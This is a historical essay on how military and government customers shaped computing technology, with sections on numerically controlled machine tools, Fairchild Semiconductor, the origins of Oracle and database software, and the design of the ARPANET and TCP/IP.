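Numerical control runs a machine tool, such as a milling machine, from a list of numbers. A programmer works out the cutter's path from a mathematical description of the part, and punched tape or cards carry the instructions to motors that move the cutter. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, proposed an early version, and in 1949 the Air Force gave him a contract to develop it. He brought in the same MIT laboratory that had started Whirlwind. MIT's engineers expanded his fairly simple plan to include continuous control of the cutter in three directions,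 and they demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

The Air Force wanted fast jets with large, curved and very precise parts cut from solid metal. Most companies outside the aircraft industry didn't need such parts and didn't rush to buy numerically controlled machine tools. In 1955 the Air Force changed the specification for the machine tools it was stockpiling from tracer control, in which a stylus follows the outline of a model while the cutter copies it, to numerical control. It then paid to put more than 100 of the new machines into its contractors' factories. Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* puts military spending on development between 1949 and 1959 at $62 million.

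Calculating the cutter's path for a complicated part still took a long time. At MIT, Douglas Ross led work on a programming language called APT (Automatically Programmed Tools). The programmer described the part's shape in APT, and a computer calculated the cutter's movements. The Air Force paid for the work, and aircraft companies joined in. A common language suited them because a part programmed at one factory could in principle be made at another. APT suited small machine shops less well because they could not afford the large computer that early versions needed.

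Noble argues in *Forces of Production* (1984) that numerical control had equally promising alternatives, which managers and engineers rejected because these methods left control of production with skilled workers. One was record-playback, which General Electric developed in 1946 and 1947. A skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded every movement on tape, and the machine then played the tape back to make copies. The machinist in effect wrote the program, and nobody had to describe the part mathematically. The Air Force, which cared more about performance than cost, gave numerical control a market that more cost-conscious buyers had not provided.

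Record-playback also had clear technical limits. It can reproduce only what a machinist can cut in the first place, and nobody can steer a cutter smoothly along a complicated surface in several directions at once. It also copies the machinist's mistakes, and a small design change may mean making a new first part. A reference article from EBSCO says numerical control won because it could automate general-purpose machine tools and because it gave management more control. Both reasons may be correct, but the technical one is enough to explain the choice for a jet fighter's wing. Noble's explanation is more plausible for shops that made simpler parts, where record-playback might have done the job for less money. Factories later used the same method with paint-spraying robots, which workers taught by guiding them through the movements.

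A second criticism concerns the effect on workers' skills. In the letters pages of the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner, who ran a company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, accepted that large aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting. But he said those companies held fewer than 10 percent of the installed machines. Most were in job shops, small firms that make parts to order, where he saw workers gaining skills. Kuttner had a business interest in the technology, but he also knew the shops. In the same pages, Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, admired its history of how numerical control arose but doubted that automation almost inevitably takes skill away from workers.

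Later evidence on jobs partly supports each side. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, an economics working paper covering 1970 to 2010, found that industries more exposed to computerised machine tools became more productive and employed fewer production workers. That fits Noble's worry about labour. But union members were shielded from the job losses, which fits poorly with the claim that managers used the machines to break the power of organised machinists. The paper can't settle whether record-playback would have been better for anyone, because it compares industries that adopted more or less of the method that won.

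Japan offers a partial test of that. Japanese companies learned about numerical control from MIT's work, but they sold mostly to civilian customers, many of them small firms. By the early 1980s they had taken a large part of the American market with machines that were smaller, simpler and cheaper than the ones American makers had designed around aerospace. They still used numerical control, so the method evidently had merits that didn't depend on the Air Force. This suggests that the Air Force had less influence on the choice of numerical control than on which version of it American companies got good at making. But cheap microprocessors had also arrived by then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the customer.

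### Is there an undistorted path to compare with?

Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, objected to the word "distortion" because it implies that physics had a proper course to depart from. He thought it had none. In his view, physics is whatever physicists do in their circumstances, and patrons have always influenced those circumstances. Roger Geiger, who studies the history of American universities, similarly objected that before the war universities had depended on foundations, companies and wealthy donors, which had preferences of their own.

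Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, adds that physics flourished on defence funding and became more diverse. Microelectronics and high-energy particle physics both grew, though the latter had no obvious military use. Universities and national laboratories got accelerators the size of factory buildings and used them to discover new particles. This work is hard to reconcile with the idea that the military turned physicists into makers of gadgets.

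Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, find that later historians have moved toward a similar view, that military money made much research possible but didn't determine its results. One military-funded project interviewed refugees from the Soviet Union and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the patron dictated the answers, but a weaker one to Forman and Leslie, who mainly object to which questions received money.

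Leslie had conceded in his book that nobody can go back to the start of the Cold War and follow the paths that scientists didn't take. That rules out the most sweeping version of the charge, that computing or physics as a whole left its natural course and that the world is worse off for it.

Historians can still test narrower claims. ADIS and record-playback both existed, so historians can examine who rejected them and the reasons they gave. This evidence can show that a choice had little to do with cost, but not how the rejected technology would have turned out after another $62 million of development.

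Physics, a neighbouring field, offers another comparison. Kaiser shows that the number of new American doctorates in physics grew twice as fast after the war as in all fields combined, and later fell more sharply. The population of graduate-school age was shrinking during the rise and growing during the fall, so demography doesn't explain either change. Policy and incentives drew people into physics, some of whom would presumably have done something else otherwise.

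Isaac (2007), in *The Human Sciences in Cold War America*, criticizes histories of the social sciences for crediting the Cold War with trends that had begun between the wars. Histories of computing need the same care. The idea of electronic calculation came before the military money, since by 1940 engineers at the National Cash Register company had built a prototype electronic calculator in the company's own laboratory. The military has a better claim to large-scale real-time computing, which the Navy and the Air Force were the first to fund.

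Gaps in knowledge are perhaps the best evidence that a patron steered a field, because researchers can discover them later, without having to guess how the field would otherwise have developed. *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of Naomi Oreskes's 2021 book of the same name, describes several in oceanography, where the US Navy was the dominant patron. The Navy had little use for marine biology, so oceanographers neglected it, including research on how the Navy's own equipment harmed sea life. When scientists later wanted to measure ocean temperatures with sound, they first had to study the effect on marine mammals. Secrecy rules also kept ocean data out of open discussion and slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics. But the Navy's interest in sonar drew attention to the thermocline, a layer in which temperature changes quickly with depth, which almost everyone else had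 ignored.

Oreskes's history also gives a reason to be careful with participants' accounts. She found that oceanographers had worked on military problems and later described the work as pure science, although they liked to claim that they had presented their real interests as military ones to get money from the Navy. Engineers who recall that they would have built the same computer for any customer may be right, but their letters and budgets from the time are better evidence than their memoirs. Whirlwind's budgets show the flight simulator disappearing from the plans as the group looked for a customer who would keep paying.

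## The view that firms kept their own course: Fairchild and database software

Gordon Moore, who ran Fairchild Semiconductor's laboratory, estimated that government contracts took up only about 5 percent of the lab's effort in 1962, even though the government was the only buyer of integrated circuits that year.

Figures like Moore's support the view that firms kept their own course. On this view, founders took state orders when it suited them, accepted few conditions and aimed at civilian markets from the start. State money may have helped them reach those markets sooner, but they had already decided to pursue them.

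Moore gave his estimate in a progress report in January 1963, long before anyone was writing the history of Silicon Valley, so it is less likely to reflect founders' fondness for saying that their firms kept their own course.

### Fairchild sold parts and avoided research contracts

Eight scientists and engineers, including Moore and Robert Noyce, founded Fairchild Semiconductor in 1957 with $1.38 million from Fairchild Camera and Instrument. They signed the contract fifteen days before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The founders had not planned on Sputnik, but Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* calls their timing impeccable, because military contractors were rushing to make electronics smaller. Their first order, in 1958, came from IBM, which bought 100 transistors at $150 each for a computer in the B-70 bomber.

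That order was typical of Fairchild's military business, which came mostly through contractors. Berlin (2001), in *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968*, finds that the company did very little work directly for the government. Noyce, Moore and the manufacturing manager Charlie Sporck all told interviewers that Fairchild disliked government contracts. Noyce objected mainly because he thought people who did research on government money stopped caring whether they wasted it.

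Fairchild did take some research contracts. Moore wrote in the same report that they had given the laboratory "invaluable experience". Harry Sello, another early employee, recalled that the company chose projects that the government needed and that would also help Fairchild sell commercial products. Choosing contracts this way lets a firm get paid for work it already wanted to do.

In the simple model of steering by revenue, a maker of integrated circuits would have designed them entirely for the government in 1962, when it was the only customer. But between 1962 and 1968 the government bought $402 million of the $828 million worth of circuits that American firms sold, or 49 percent. A maker who foresaw those sales, and valued a future dollar as much as a present one, would have aimed about halfway between military and civilian needs from the beginning.

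Nobody had that foresight. If anything, Noyce and Moore were too optimistic, since the market for integrated circuits took longer to develop than either had predicted.

### Fairchild cut prices to win civilian buyers

Civilian buyers had a good reason to wait. A circuit works only if every transistor in it works. If 90 percent of transistors are good, a circuit with 20 of them has about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of working, so the manufacturer throws away about seven circuits for each one it can sell. For this reason, some people in the industry at the time expected circuits of that size to be very expensive.

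Fairchild responded with what Berlin calls a series of drastic price cuts, including the 1964 cut that its competitors complained about. It kept cutting until an integrated circuit cost less than buying the separate components and connecting them. Berlin considers this pricing an important part of the invention itself, because most buyers had little use for the circuit until it was the cheaper option.

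The company made other moves that are hard to explain as service to the military. In 1963 it set up a plant in Hong Kong, where labour was cheap. By 1965 it was shipping one family of circuits in quantities of half a million or more, over twice the number of gates in all the Block I Apollo computers. In October 1967 it put a programme explaining integrated circuits on 32 television stations and estimated that two million people watched. The programme suggests that the company wanted customers beyond missile contractors, who already knew about integrated circuits.

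Fairchild's price cuts and television programmes show that it wanted civilian customers, but they do not show that it could have offered such low prices without the earlier military and space orders.

### What a missile contractor changed at Fairchild

Fairchild could refuse research money and still change how it made transistors to suit a buyer. Autonetics, the contractor for the Minuteman missile's guidance system, bought transistors from Fairchild. According to the historian Christophe Lécuyer, whose work Berlin cites, the contract required Fairchild to tighten its manufacturing discipline, document its processes and build special production lines for highly reliable parts.

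Lécuyer also connects Autonetics to the planar process, Fairchild's most important invention. In the company's first transistors, a loose particle inside the case could land on an exposed part of the silicon and ruin the device. Jean Hoerni, one of the founders, solved this by leaving a protective layer of oxide over the sensitive area. Noyce then based his integrated circuit on the same process. Autonetics needed transistors that would not fail in a missile, which gave Fairchild a strong reason to develop the process. But Hoerni had written down the idea in December 1957, before Fairchild had sold anything. Autonetics therefore probably affected when Fairchild finished the process more than whether anyone there would think of it.

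The Autonetics contract, the best-documented military influence on Fairchild, pushed the company to pay more attention to production. Some scholars argue that military customers usually had the opposite effect, because the armed services paid for one advanced prototype after another and so taught electronics firms to care about research and neglect production. Berlin points out that Fairchild had this culture with hardly any direct government work. By the late 1960s, a reporter wrote that almost no engineer there seemed to want a job in production.

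It is also unclear how much Fairchild's policy on research contracts mattered. Texas Instruments accepted Air Force research money and designed custom circuits for Minuteman, and it too became a leading supplier to civilian customers. If a firm could take the money and still reach the same market, it did not have to refuse the money to stay independent. Fairchild's refusal is better evidence of what its founders wanted than of what would have happened if they had accepted.

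### Where databases came from

Software is a different test because a small company can write it without a factory and so needs less money from its first customer. A database is a store of data that many programs and people can use, and a database management system is the software that organises and protects that data.

The historian Thomas Haigh traces the term "data base" to the military command systems of around 1960, and in particular to the System Development Corporation, which wrote the software for SAGE. The company used the term for the shared pool of information that a command system's operators and programs drew on. It also helped spread the term by holding symposia on the subject in 1963 and 1965.

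Businesses got the word "database" largely from the military, but much of the software came from companies trying to keep track of their own affairs. In the 1950s companies wrote general programs for updating files and printing reports, so that they wouldn't need a new program for every report, and they shared some of them through user groups. One influential set came from Hanford, a plutonium plant that General Electric ran for the Atomic Energy Commission, although the programs did ordinary office work. In the early 1960s Charles Bachman, also at General Electric, wrote what many historians consider the first database management system to help the company run its factories.

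IBM's Information Management System (IMS) owes more to a government programme. North American Aviation, which built the Apollo spacecraft, had to keep track of an enormous list of parts. In 1966 IBM began working on the problem with North American and the tractor maker Caterpillar. The system was running at North American's plant in Downey, California, by August 1968, and IBM put it on general sale the next year.

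IMS stores data in a hierarchy, like a family tree. This suits a parts list, since a spacecraft contains assemblies, which contain smaller assemblies, which contain parts. The structure works less well for other queries. Commoncog's *When Databases Were a Hot Technology*, a business case that draws on Matthew Symonds's biography of Oracle founder Larry Ellison, gives the example of paying an employee called Bob. A program has to find the list of departments, then the finance department, then Bob's record, and finally his pay.

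As with integrated circuits, a civilian company had much the same need as the space programme, since a tractor is also made of assemblies and parts. Caterpillar was involved from the start, which suggests that Apollo did not force this design on everyone else.

In 1970 the IBM researcher Edgar Codd proposed a more flexible design called the relational model. It keeps data in tables that a user can combine in any way, without knowing how the computer stores them. His colleagues then built an experimental system and SQL, a language for querying it, and published their work. Roger Sippl, founder of the database company Informix, told a meeting recorded by the Computer History Museum (2007) that he was amazed Codd had developed the model without a customer driving it.

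IBM was slow to sell a relational database, partly because IMS was so profitable. IMS, which began with Apollo, therefore helped leave an opening for another company.

### Three events that became one story

Ellison founded the company now called Oracle in 1977 with Bob Miner and Ed Oates. Popular accounts often say that the CIA hired them to build a database under the code name Oracle, and that they finished a year early and used the spare time to turn it into a product. eWeek's *Partners Found Software Development Laboratories* and Academy of Achievement's *Larry J. Ellison* give roughly this account. Gizmodo's *Larry Ellison's Oracle Started as a CIA Project* attributes the company's existence partly to the CIA's wish for a relational database.

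These accounts combine three separate events, with different customers.

| Event | Who paid | What the founders gained |
|---|---|---|
| Work at Ampex on a very large computer memory, code-named Oracle, in the early to mid-1970s | The CIA, through Ampex | Contacts at the agency, and later a name |
| Consulting job from 1977, writing software for a storage system | Omex, a private company | Money and time to build a prototype |
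| First shipment of the database, 1979 | The CIA | A first customer, and money to finish the product |

The consulting job matters most here because it paid for the prototype. Ellison was working at Omex when the company needed software for its storage system. His new firm won the contract with a bid of $400,000, a third of the next lowest. Ken Jacobs, who joined Oracle in 1981 as its eighteenth employee, said in the Computer History Museum's *RDBMS Workshop* (2007) that the founders finished a consulting project early and under budget and used the extra money to build their first database. At another session of the meeting, he said that contract was with the government. The account naming Omex is more believable because it gives a price and a reason for the deal, and Jacobs wasn't there at the time.

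The dates suggest that Omex paid for the prototype and that the CIA bought a product the founders had already begun, rather than commissioning it from nothing. A commission would have given the agency a much stronger claim to have set the company's direction. Oracle's anniversary history, *Defying Conventional Wisdom*, has Version 1 running in 1978, and the company shipped nothing to the CIA until the following year. According to Commoncog, the CIA's Dave Roberts chose the company partly because it had already committed to SQL. He also knew Miner from Ampex.

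Two pieces of evidence suggest that the CIA did influence Oracle's course. Mike Humphries, who joined Oracle in 1984, recalled Miner saying that the founders had flipped a coin to choose between writing a compiler for another customer and building a relational database for the CIA, though Humphries doubted that Ellison would have let a coin decide. The CIA may also have introduced Ellison to the relational idea. Commoncog says he came across it in a meeting with the agency while he was at Ampex, although the IBM papers later gave him something he could build from.

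### Early money, and who else might have won

The CIA paid Oracle when the company had few other sources of money. Ellison remembered venture capitalists refusing to see him once they heard he wanted to talk about software. Income from the agency let the company finish its product instead of looking for investors. The founders called the first release Version 2, because Ellison thought nobody would buy Version 1 of a new kind of database from a few unknown programmers in California.

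Other agencies soon followed. By the time Jacobs arrived in 1981, customers included Wright-Patterson Air Force Base and Fort Meade, the Army post in Maryland where the NSA has its headquarters. One of his first sales was to the Food and Drug Administration. That sale may have been worth far more to Oracle than the agency paid, because drug companies then bought Oracle too so they could share data with their regulator.

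Jacobs worked in the Washington office, so he knew more government customers than commercial ones, but he mentioned that Oracle had both. None of the participants gave the government's share of Oracle's early revenue. The closest figure is from 2001, when Route Fifty's *Larry Ellison, Oracle's ultimate salesman* reported that sales to government still brought in a quarter of the company's revenue of more than $10 billion a year.

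These customers were also unusually patient. Roger Bamford, who joined Oracle in 1984, said in the *Oracle* session of a 1995 reunion of database engineers that early customers had to copy out all their data every day because they could expect the database to destroy it. They put up with this because they mostly used the database to answer questions, not to run their daily business.

Jacobs remembered visiting a military site where a national security system depended on Oracle and had run into the Halloween problem. In one version of this error, a user tells the database to give everyone a 10 percent raise. Each raise moves an employee further down the list the computer is working through, so the computer reaches the same person again and gives another raise. Jacobs told the customer that the next version had fixed it. The customer replied that this was "a hell of a way to release a product".

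Relational databases would almost certainly have reached the market without the CIA. The timesharing company Tymshare offered one called Magnum in 1976, and at least one customer ran orders and billing on it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote another, Ingres, which became a commercial product after 1980. Sippl arrived at similar ideas after working on a database of nuclear power plant parts at the engineering company Bechtel, and later founded Informix. IBM also eventually sold a relational database.

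It is much less certain that Oracle would have won without the CIA. Ingres was its main early competitor, and even people who later worked at Oracle said that Ingres had the better technology at first. Oracle had SQL, aggressive salespeople and a product already on sale, but without the CIA it might have run out of money before having a product on sale made a difference. The state may have had a large effect on which firm succeeded, even if it hardly affected whether relational databases came into use.

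### Which features came from the agencies?

The participants' recollections make it possible to ask about the product one feature at a time.

| Choice | Main origin, according to participants and Commoncog | Part that agencies played |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | IBM's published research | The CIA liked the choice |
| The PDP-11, the first computer it ran on | Disputed | Possibly decisive |
| Running on many makes of computer | Commercial strategy | Little sign of any |
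| Security audits and access controls | Military security requirements | Intelligence agencies explained their needs |
| One database for several levels of secrecy | An NSA contract | The NSA paid for it |

The strongest evidence concerns SQL. Ellison credits IBM's papers, and Bamford said the founders implemented the published specification and added features that customers wanted. The original code looked to Bamford as if somebody had written it with only a computer and a paper describing the language. Ellison also wanted his error codes to match IBM's. He telephoned Don Chamberlin, one of the inventors of SQL, to ask for them, but IBM's lawyers refused.

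Participants disagree about why the PDP-11, a small computer made by the Digital Equipment Corporation, was chosen. Humphries thought the CIA drove the choice, perhaps because the machine would fit on a submarine. Jacobs suggested that it was simply affordable, but admitted he had no first-hand knowledge. Ellison had already written a database for the PDP-11 at Ampex, and he hoped to avoid competing with IBM on large computers. These reasons are enough to explain the choice without the CIA, though they don't rule out its influence.

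Oracle had a clear commercial reason to make its database portable. In 1983 it released a version rewritten in the programming language C, which was easier to move to other machines. Customers could then shop around for cheaper hardware, and Bamford explained that Oracle collected some of what they saved. Oracle did move the database to a military-oriented computer from the Harris company, but by then it was moving its software to almost anything a customer owned.

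The agencies' influence is clearest in security. Jacobs worked with intelligence agencies to understand their needs and studied the "orange book", the Defense Department's criteria for judging whether an operating system was secure. No such criteria existed for databases, so he tried to work out how the orange book would apply to them. This led to Oracle's tools for recording who had done what in a database, and eventually to an official security rating. Jacobs also helped add roles to the SQL standard. Roles let an administrator give a whole group of users the same permissions. Ordinary companies could use these features too.

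Agencies may have influenced smaller features that nobody at these meetings thought to mention. Bamford remarked that Oracle added what customers wanted, without identifying the customers, and several of Oracle's earliest customers were agencies. Old change requests and bug lists would be better evidence of this influence than anyone's memory of the company's strategy.

Even the secure database that Oracle built for the NSA may not have been the agency's idea alone. The NSA wanted top secret, secret and unclassified data in one database, with each user able to see only what their clearance allowed, and it asked only Oracle to bid. But Jacobs had already worked with the agency on its requirements, and he said that he was "basically" behind the request it sent. He then wrote Oracle's winning proposal. The NSA paid for the database, but drafts of the request would be needed to tell how much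 of the idea came from the agency and how much from Oracle.

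## The view that the terms of purchase decide: the early internet

In the mid-1970s the engineer Vint Cerf worked on two networking projects for Defense Department agencies. One produced TCP/IP, the rules that computers on the internet still use to exchange data. Cerf and his colleague Robert Kahn published the first version in 1974, and anyone could use it. The other project was a secure network for the NSA. The agency had classified its encryption tools, so Cerf could not share them with the people designing TCP/IP.

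On this view, a state customer's effect on a technology depends mainly on the terms of purchase. These terms cover secrecy, standards and rival suppliers, as well as whether the buyer sets only the aim or also the design. The historian Janet Abbate and the economist David Mowery provide much of the evidence, though both also credit other causes, such as users and antitrust law.

### What ARPA bought from BBN

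A telephone call in the 1960s occupied a circuit for as long as it lasted. Packet switching instead breaks a message into small pieces, sends each one separately, and reassembles them at the other end. Paul Baran at RAND and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory proposed it independently, Baran in 1964 and Davies in 1965, according to *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet* (Abbate, 2001).

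ARPA paid to try the idea on a large scale. In December 1968 it hired Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an engineering firm with close ties to MIT, to build the computers that would pass packets between sites. The network, called the ARPANET, used telephone lines leased from AT&T. It began with four sites, and Mowery and Simcoe report in *Is the Internet a U.S. Invention?* that it had more than 100 by 1975.

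People still disagree about why ARPA wanted the ARPANET. American Heritage emphasises military command, explaining that the Pentagon wanted battlefield terminals to reach computers at headquarters while it was moving its command posts underground to survive a nuclear attack. The Internet Society's *A Brief History of the Internet* (1997), which several of the network's builders wrote, calls the link between the ARPANET and nuclear war a false rumour that grew out of an unrelated RAND study of secure voice communication. Mowery and Simcoe think the main motive was to let researchers share a few scarce computers, although they add that some researchers hoped for a network less vulnerable to attack than the telephone system.

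The sharing explanation has weaknesses too. Many of ARPA's contractors said they would rather have their own machines. Abbate thinks ARPA overstated the savings, since it might not have bought all the extra computers without the network. Computers were also getting cheaper so fast that, a few years later, buying more might have cost less than building the network. She suspects the savings mattered more to ARPA's sponsors in Congress than to the people doing the work.

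Sharing computers is still the better-supported motive for the ARPANET, and survival under attack became important later, when ARPA began joining different networks together. But ARPA never held the network to either purpose, which matters more for the argument about terms. In 1973 programmers added electronic mail, which soon became more popular than using distant computers. *Inventing the Internet* (Abbate, 1999) attributes much of the internet's success to users who could shape the network to their own ends. A contract as exact as the ones for Minuteman's circuits would have given them less room to do that.

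ARPA also left its researchers to work out many of the technical rules among themselves. In 1969 Steve Crocker, a graduate student at UCLA, started the Requests for Comments, a series of informal notes in which anyone on the project could propose or criticise a rule. In *Behind the Net*, an early history of the network, Michael Hauben considers ARPA's style of managing its contractors crucial to the ARPANET's success.

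### How TCP/IP spread

ARPA had a second packet network that used radio, and it wanted people on that network to use the large computers on the ARPANET. Cerf and Kahn proposed leaving each network as it was and connecting them with a machine called a gateway, which would pass packets between them. Their Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) made sure data arrived complete and in order. Engineers later split off the Internet Protocol (IP), which only addresses and forwards packets, without guaranteeing delivery.

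The Defense Department adopted TCP/IP as a standard in 1980. ARPA then told every ARPANET site to switch to it on 1 January 1983. Because ARPA paid for the network, it could cut off any site that refused. Later that year the department moved its operational military sites to a separate network, MILNET, which it could guard more closely without imposing the same restrictions on universities.

ARPA also paid the University of California, Berkeley, to build TCP/IP into its version of the Unix operating system. Berkeley charged only a nominal fee for the software, which academic computing researchers already used widely. When the National Science Foundation later built a national network for universities, it chose TCP/IP partly for this reason. That choice created a large group of users, which made the protocols more attractive to everyone else.

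TCP/IP's success was still not certain. IBM and the Digital Equipment Corporation each sold networks that used their own protocols, and the federal government later mandated a rival family of protocols, though the mandate failed. Mowery and Simcoe credit TCP/IP's success to its reliability and good timing as well as its openness. ARPA also paid for a working version that universities could install, which may have mattered as much as publishing the design.

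The National Science Foundation's own terms were less open. It barred most commercial traffic from the main lines of its network, which gave companies a reason to build private networks alongside it. The restriction therefore helped create the commercial internet, so closed terms do not always slow a technology's spread.

### Why survival came first and accounting last

*The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) lists seven goals in order of importance. David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who had helped lead the design, argues that a different order would have produced an entirely different network.

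| Rank | Goal | What the designers did about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep communicating when networks or gateways fail | Kept the record of each conversation in the computers at either end |
| 2 | Support several types of service | Separated TCP from IP |
| 3 | Accommodate many kinds of network | Required little more of a network than that it carry packets fairly reliably |
| 4 | Let different organisations manage their own parts | Let them run their own gateways, but with poor tools for controlling routes |
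| 5 | Be cost-effective | Accepted long packet headers and some wasteful resending |
| 6 | Make it easy to attach a computer | Left most of the work to the attached computer, which made this harder |
| 7 | Account for the use of resources | Very little |

The first goal shaped the design most. When two computers communicate, something has to keep a record of which packets have arrived. Some networks kept that record in the switches along the route. Suppose a conversation passes through ten switches, each holding part of the record with no backup. If each switch has a 1 percent chance of failing before the conversation ends, about 10 percent of such conversations will break (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

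The internet's designers kept the record of each conversation only in the two computers at its ends. If a switch fails, the packets can take another route and the conversation can continue where it left off. The record is lost only if one of the two computers fails, which ends the conversation anyway. Clark calls this "fate-sharing".

Clark attributes the top and bottom of the list to the customer. Surviving damage came first because the military expected to use the network in hostile conditions. Accounting came last because wartime commanders care more about getting whatever equipment they have into use than about keeping detailed accounts of it. He thinks the designers of a mainly commercial network would have reversed the two.

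A military need also influenced the second goal, because commanders wanted to hold voice conferences over the network. When a packet goes missing, TCP has it resent and holds back everything behind it, which can ruin live speech. A listener would hardly notice a short silence in place of the missing packet. The designers separated IP from TCP partly so that speech could use IP's simpler service, and video calls now benefit from that decision.

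Two BBN engineers wrote in 1977 that the measures that made the ARPANET reliable cost money, added complexity and could slow the network down. Abbate likewise concludes that both the ARPANET and the internet favoured military values such as survivability and high performance over low cost and simplicity. On this evidence, the Defense Department steered the technology even though its terms were unusually open.

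There are two reasons to be careful with Clark's explanation. First, he wrote it about fifteen years after the work began, when the reasons for a design can look tidier than they were. Second, the French network CYCLADES, first demonstrated in 1972, already treated each packet independently, as TCP/IP later did, but its purpose was to link government databases, not to survive an attack. Military priorities may therefore better explain why ARPA's engineers kept to this design than where it came from.

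### What the ranking cost later

Cerf and Kahn had discussed accounting in their 1974 paper, but in 1988 the internet still had few tools for it. Customers outside the military wanted to know who was using what, so engineers had only begun to study the problem. In a commentary he added in 2013, Clark points out that the goals conflict, because it is hard to work out who should pay for a conversation when the gateways keep no record of it.

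The same design relies on each attached computer to follow the network's rules, and Clark sees few ways to control one that doesn't. This mattered little early on because there were few kinds of attached computer and the experimenters could control them. It matters far more now that anyone can connect a computer and use it to flood another with traffic.

Because cost was a low priority, the design wasted some capacity. When someone typed a single character to a distant computer, the network might carry 40 bytes of header for one byte of data, though a file sent in 1,000-byte packets had only 4 percent overhead. A company selling connections to people at terminals would have had good reason to want shorter headers.

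The word "security" does not appear in Clark's list of goals. Looking back in 2013, he found the omission odd and had trouble reconstructing what he and his colleagues had been thinking. When he drew up goals for a future internet around 2008, he put security first and economic viability third.

The internet's shortage of addresses, by contrast, has little to do with its customer. In the mid-1970s the designers considered variable-length addresses but rejected them because the machines that forward packets could not read them fast enough. The fixed-length format they chose allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for all the devices people now connect.

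### The encryption that Cerf could not share

Secrecy may explain part of the security gap. Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start* summarises Cerf's 2014 account of the classified network he had worked on at Stanford. The earliest versions of TCP/IP might have included the NSA's encryption tools, but Cerf said, "At the time I couldn't share that with my friends." Leyden's *Vint Cerf wanted to make internet secure from the start* (2014) reports that engineers had wanted a layer of encryption in the original specifications.

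If so, one part of the Defense Department was paying for an open network while another held tools that could have protected it. A *Washington Post* timeline, quoted in KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, goes further and lists NSA resistance among the obstacles Cerf and Kahn met. Cerf's remark is evidence only of a refusal to release classified tools, which is different from resisting encryption in a public network.

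Classification is a good explanation for why the first designs lacked encryption, but a poor one for why it was still missing a decade later. In 1977 three researchers published RSA, a practical method of public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate privately without first exchanging a secret key. The ARPANET switched to TCP/IP more than five years later, and in 1988 Clark still listed the internet's goals without mentioning security. By then the computers already in use and the habits of the people running them were probably bigger obstacles to encryption than secrecy.

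The NSA later tried more open terms in the Secure Data Network System, a programme it ran with contractors in the 1980s. According to CircleID (2019), some of the programme's specifications appeared in conference proceedings and then entered international standards, and internet engineers borrowed much of the work without crediting it. This reported borrowing supports the view that terms matter, since engineers could not have borrowed the work if it had stayed secret.

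### Shared transistors and second sources

The transistor is another case in which the military wanted firms to share what they knew. The armed services had begun to support Bell Laboratories' transistor research and encouraged the company to spread the results. In September 1951 Bell held a symposium for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 from universities. In 1952 it held a second symposium, on manufacturing, for firms that had paid $25,000 for a licence, and produced two thick volumes known at Bell as "the Bible".

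Much of the advice from the second symposium became obsolete because it taught firms to make the point-contact transistor, which a better design soon replaced. Bell's parent company, AT&T, also faced an antitrust suit from 1949 until it settled in 1956. Mowery suggests that the company may have avoided charging high prices for patents or parts so as not to draw attention to its market power. It is therefore hard to say how much of Bell's openness came from its military customers.

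Computers offer a clearer example, because the state had paid for the designs. In a 1945 report on the Army's EDVAC project, the mathematician John von Neumann described how a computer could store its instructions in memory. The report circulated so widely that Army patent lawyers decided nobody could patent its basic ideas. The plans for a later machine he built at Princeton with military sponsorship also went to government and university laboratories, several of which built their own versions.

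The military could also require its suppliers to share their technology. If only one firm made a part for a missile, a problem at its factory could delay the missile. The armed services therefore required a second source, another American firm that could make an electronically identical part. A patent licence gives a firm permission to make a part but not the knowledge to make one that works, so suppliers complied by exchanging designs and teaching each other enough about their manufacturing to get the same result.

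Second sourcing hurt the original supplier, which had to help train a competitor. Mowery argues that the industry as a whole gained. The rule and AT&T's cheap patent licences let more firms enter and try more approaches while nobody knew which would succeed, and competition then eliminated the weaker ones.

### The comparison with Europe

European governments also bought electronics, but on different terms. Western European defence ministries gave most of their research money and orders to established military suppliers, while the American armed services were willing to buy from firms like Texas Instruments that had little or no record of supplying them. Britain's military was also less eager than America's to spread technical information about computers.

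American firms went on to lead the semiconductor industry, but the terms of purchase were not the only difference. Franco Malerba, an economist whose comparison Mowery quotes, stresses that American military spending was much larger. America was also expanding its missile and space programmes in the late 1950s, while Britain was gradually retreating from its own. A British second-source rule would have achieved little if there were hardly any orders for a second firm to fill. Malerba also points to the terms. American policy was more flexible, and its research contracts mostly paid for development work in companies, whereas European ones more often paid for research in government and university laboratories with little connection to products.

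The same problem affects comparisons of early networks. Davies had a working packet network in Britain before the ARPANET existed, and he proposed a national one for civilian use. He won only limited support from his laboratory and the Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones, and his network never extended beyond the laboratory. A government effort to reorganise the British computer industry also cancelled the small computer he had planned to use. CYCLADES closed in 1978 after funding difficulties. Mowery and Simcoe conclude that the ARPANET stood out for its large public budget and its flexibility, which let it connect many different institutions early on, but they do not separate the effects of the two.

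SAGE, the air defence network, is a limited test of this view, because it had a huge budget but its terms were much less open, and knowledge still spread. The System Development Corporation, which wrote most of the software, had to follow Air Force pay scales and saw itself partly as a training ground, so it encouraged programmers to leave for other jobs. One of them said in the early 1980s that a large data processing project of the 1970s would quite likely have had at least one SAGE veteran. A technology can spread without open standards or second sources if there is enough money and enough people change jobs.

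In *The Internet as Collective Invention*, Langlois (2015) summarises a history by the economist Shane Greenstein and denies that the internet was in any sense a product of industrial policy. He says that government influenced it in many uncoordinated ways, and that it emerged from what economists call collective invention, in which many people build on one another's improvements. This contradicts the idea that ARPA planned the commercial internet, but it fits fairly well with the idea that ARPA's terms mattered, because people can build on one another's work only if they are allowed to see it.

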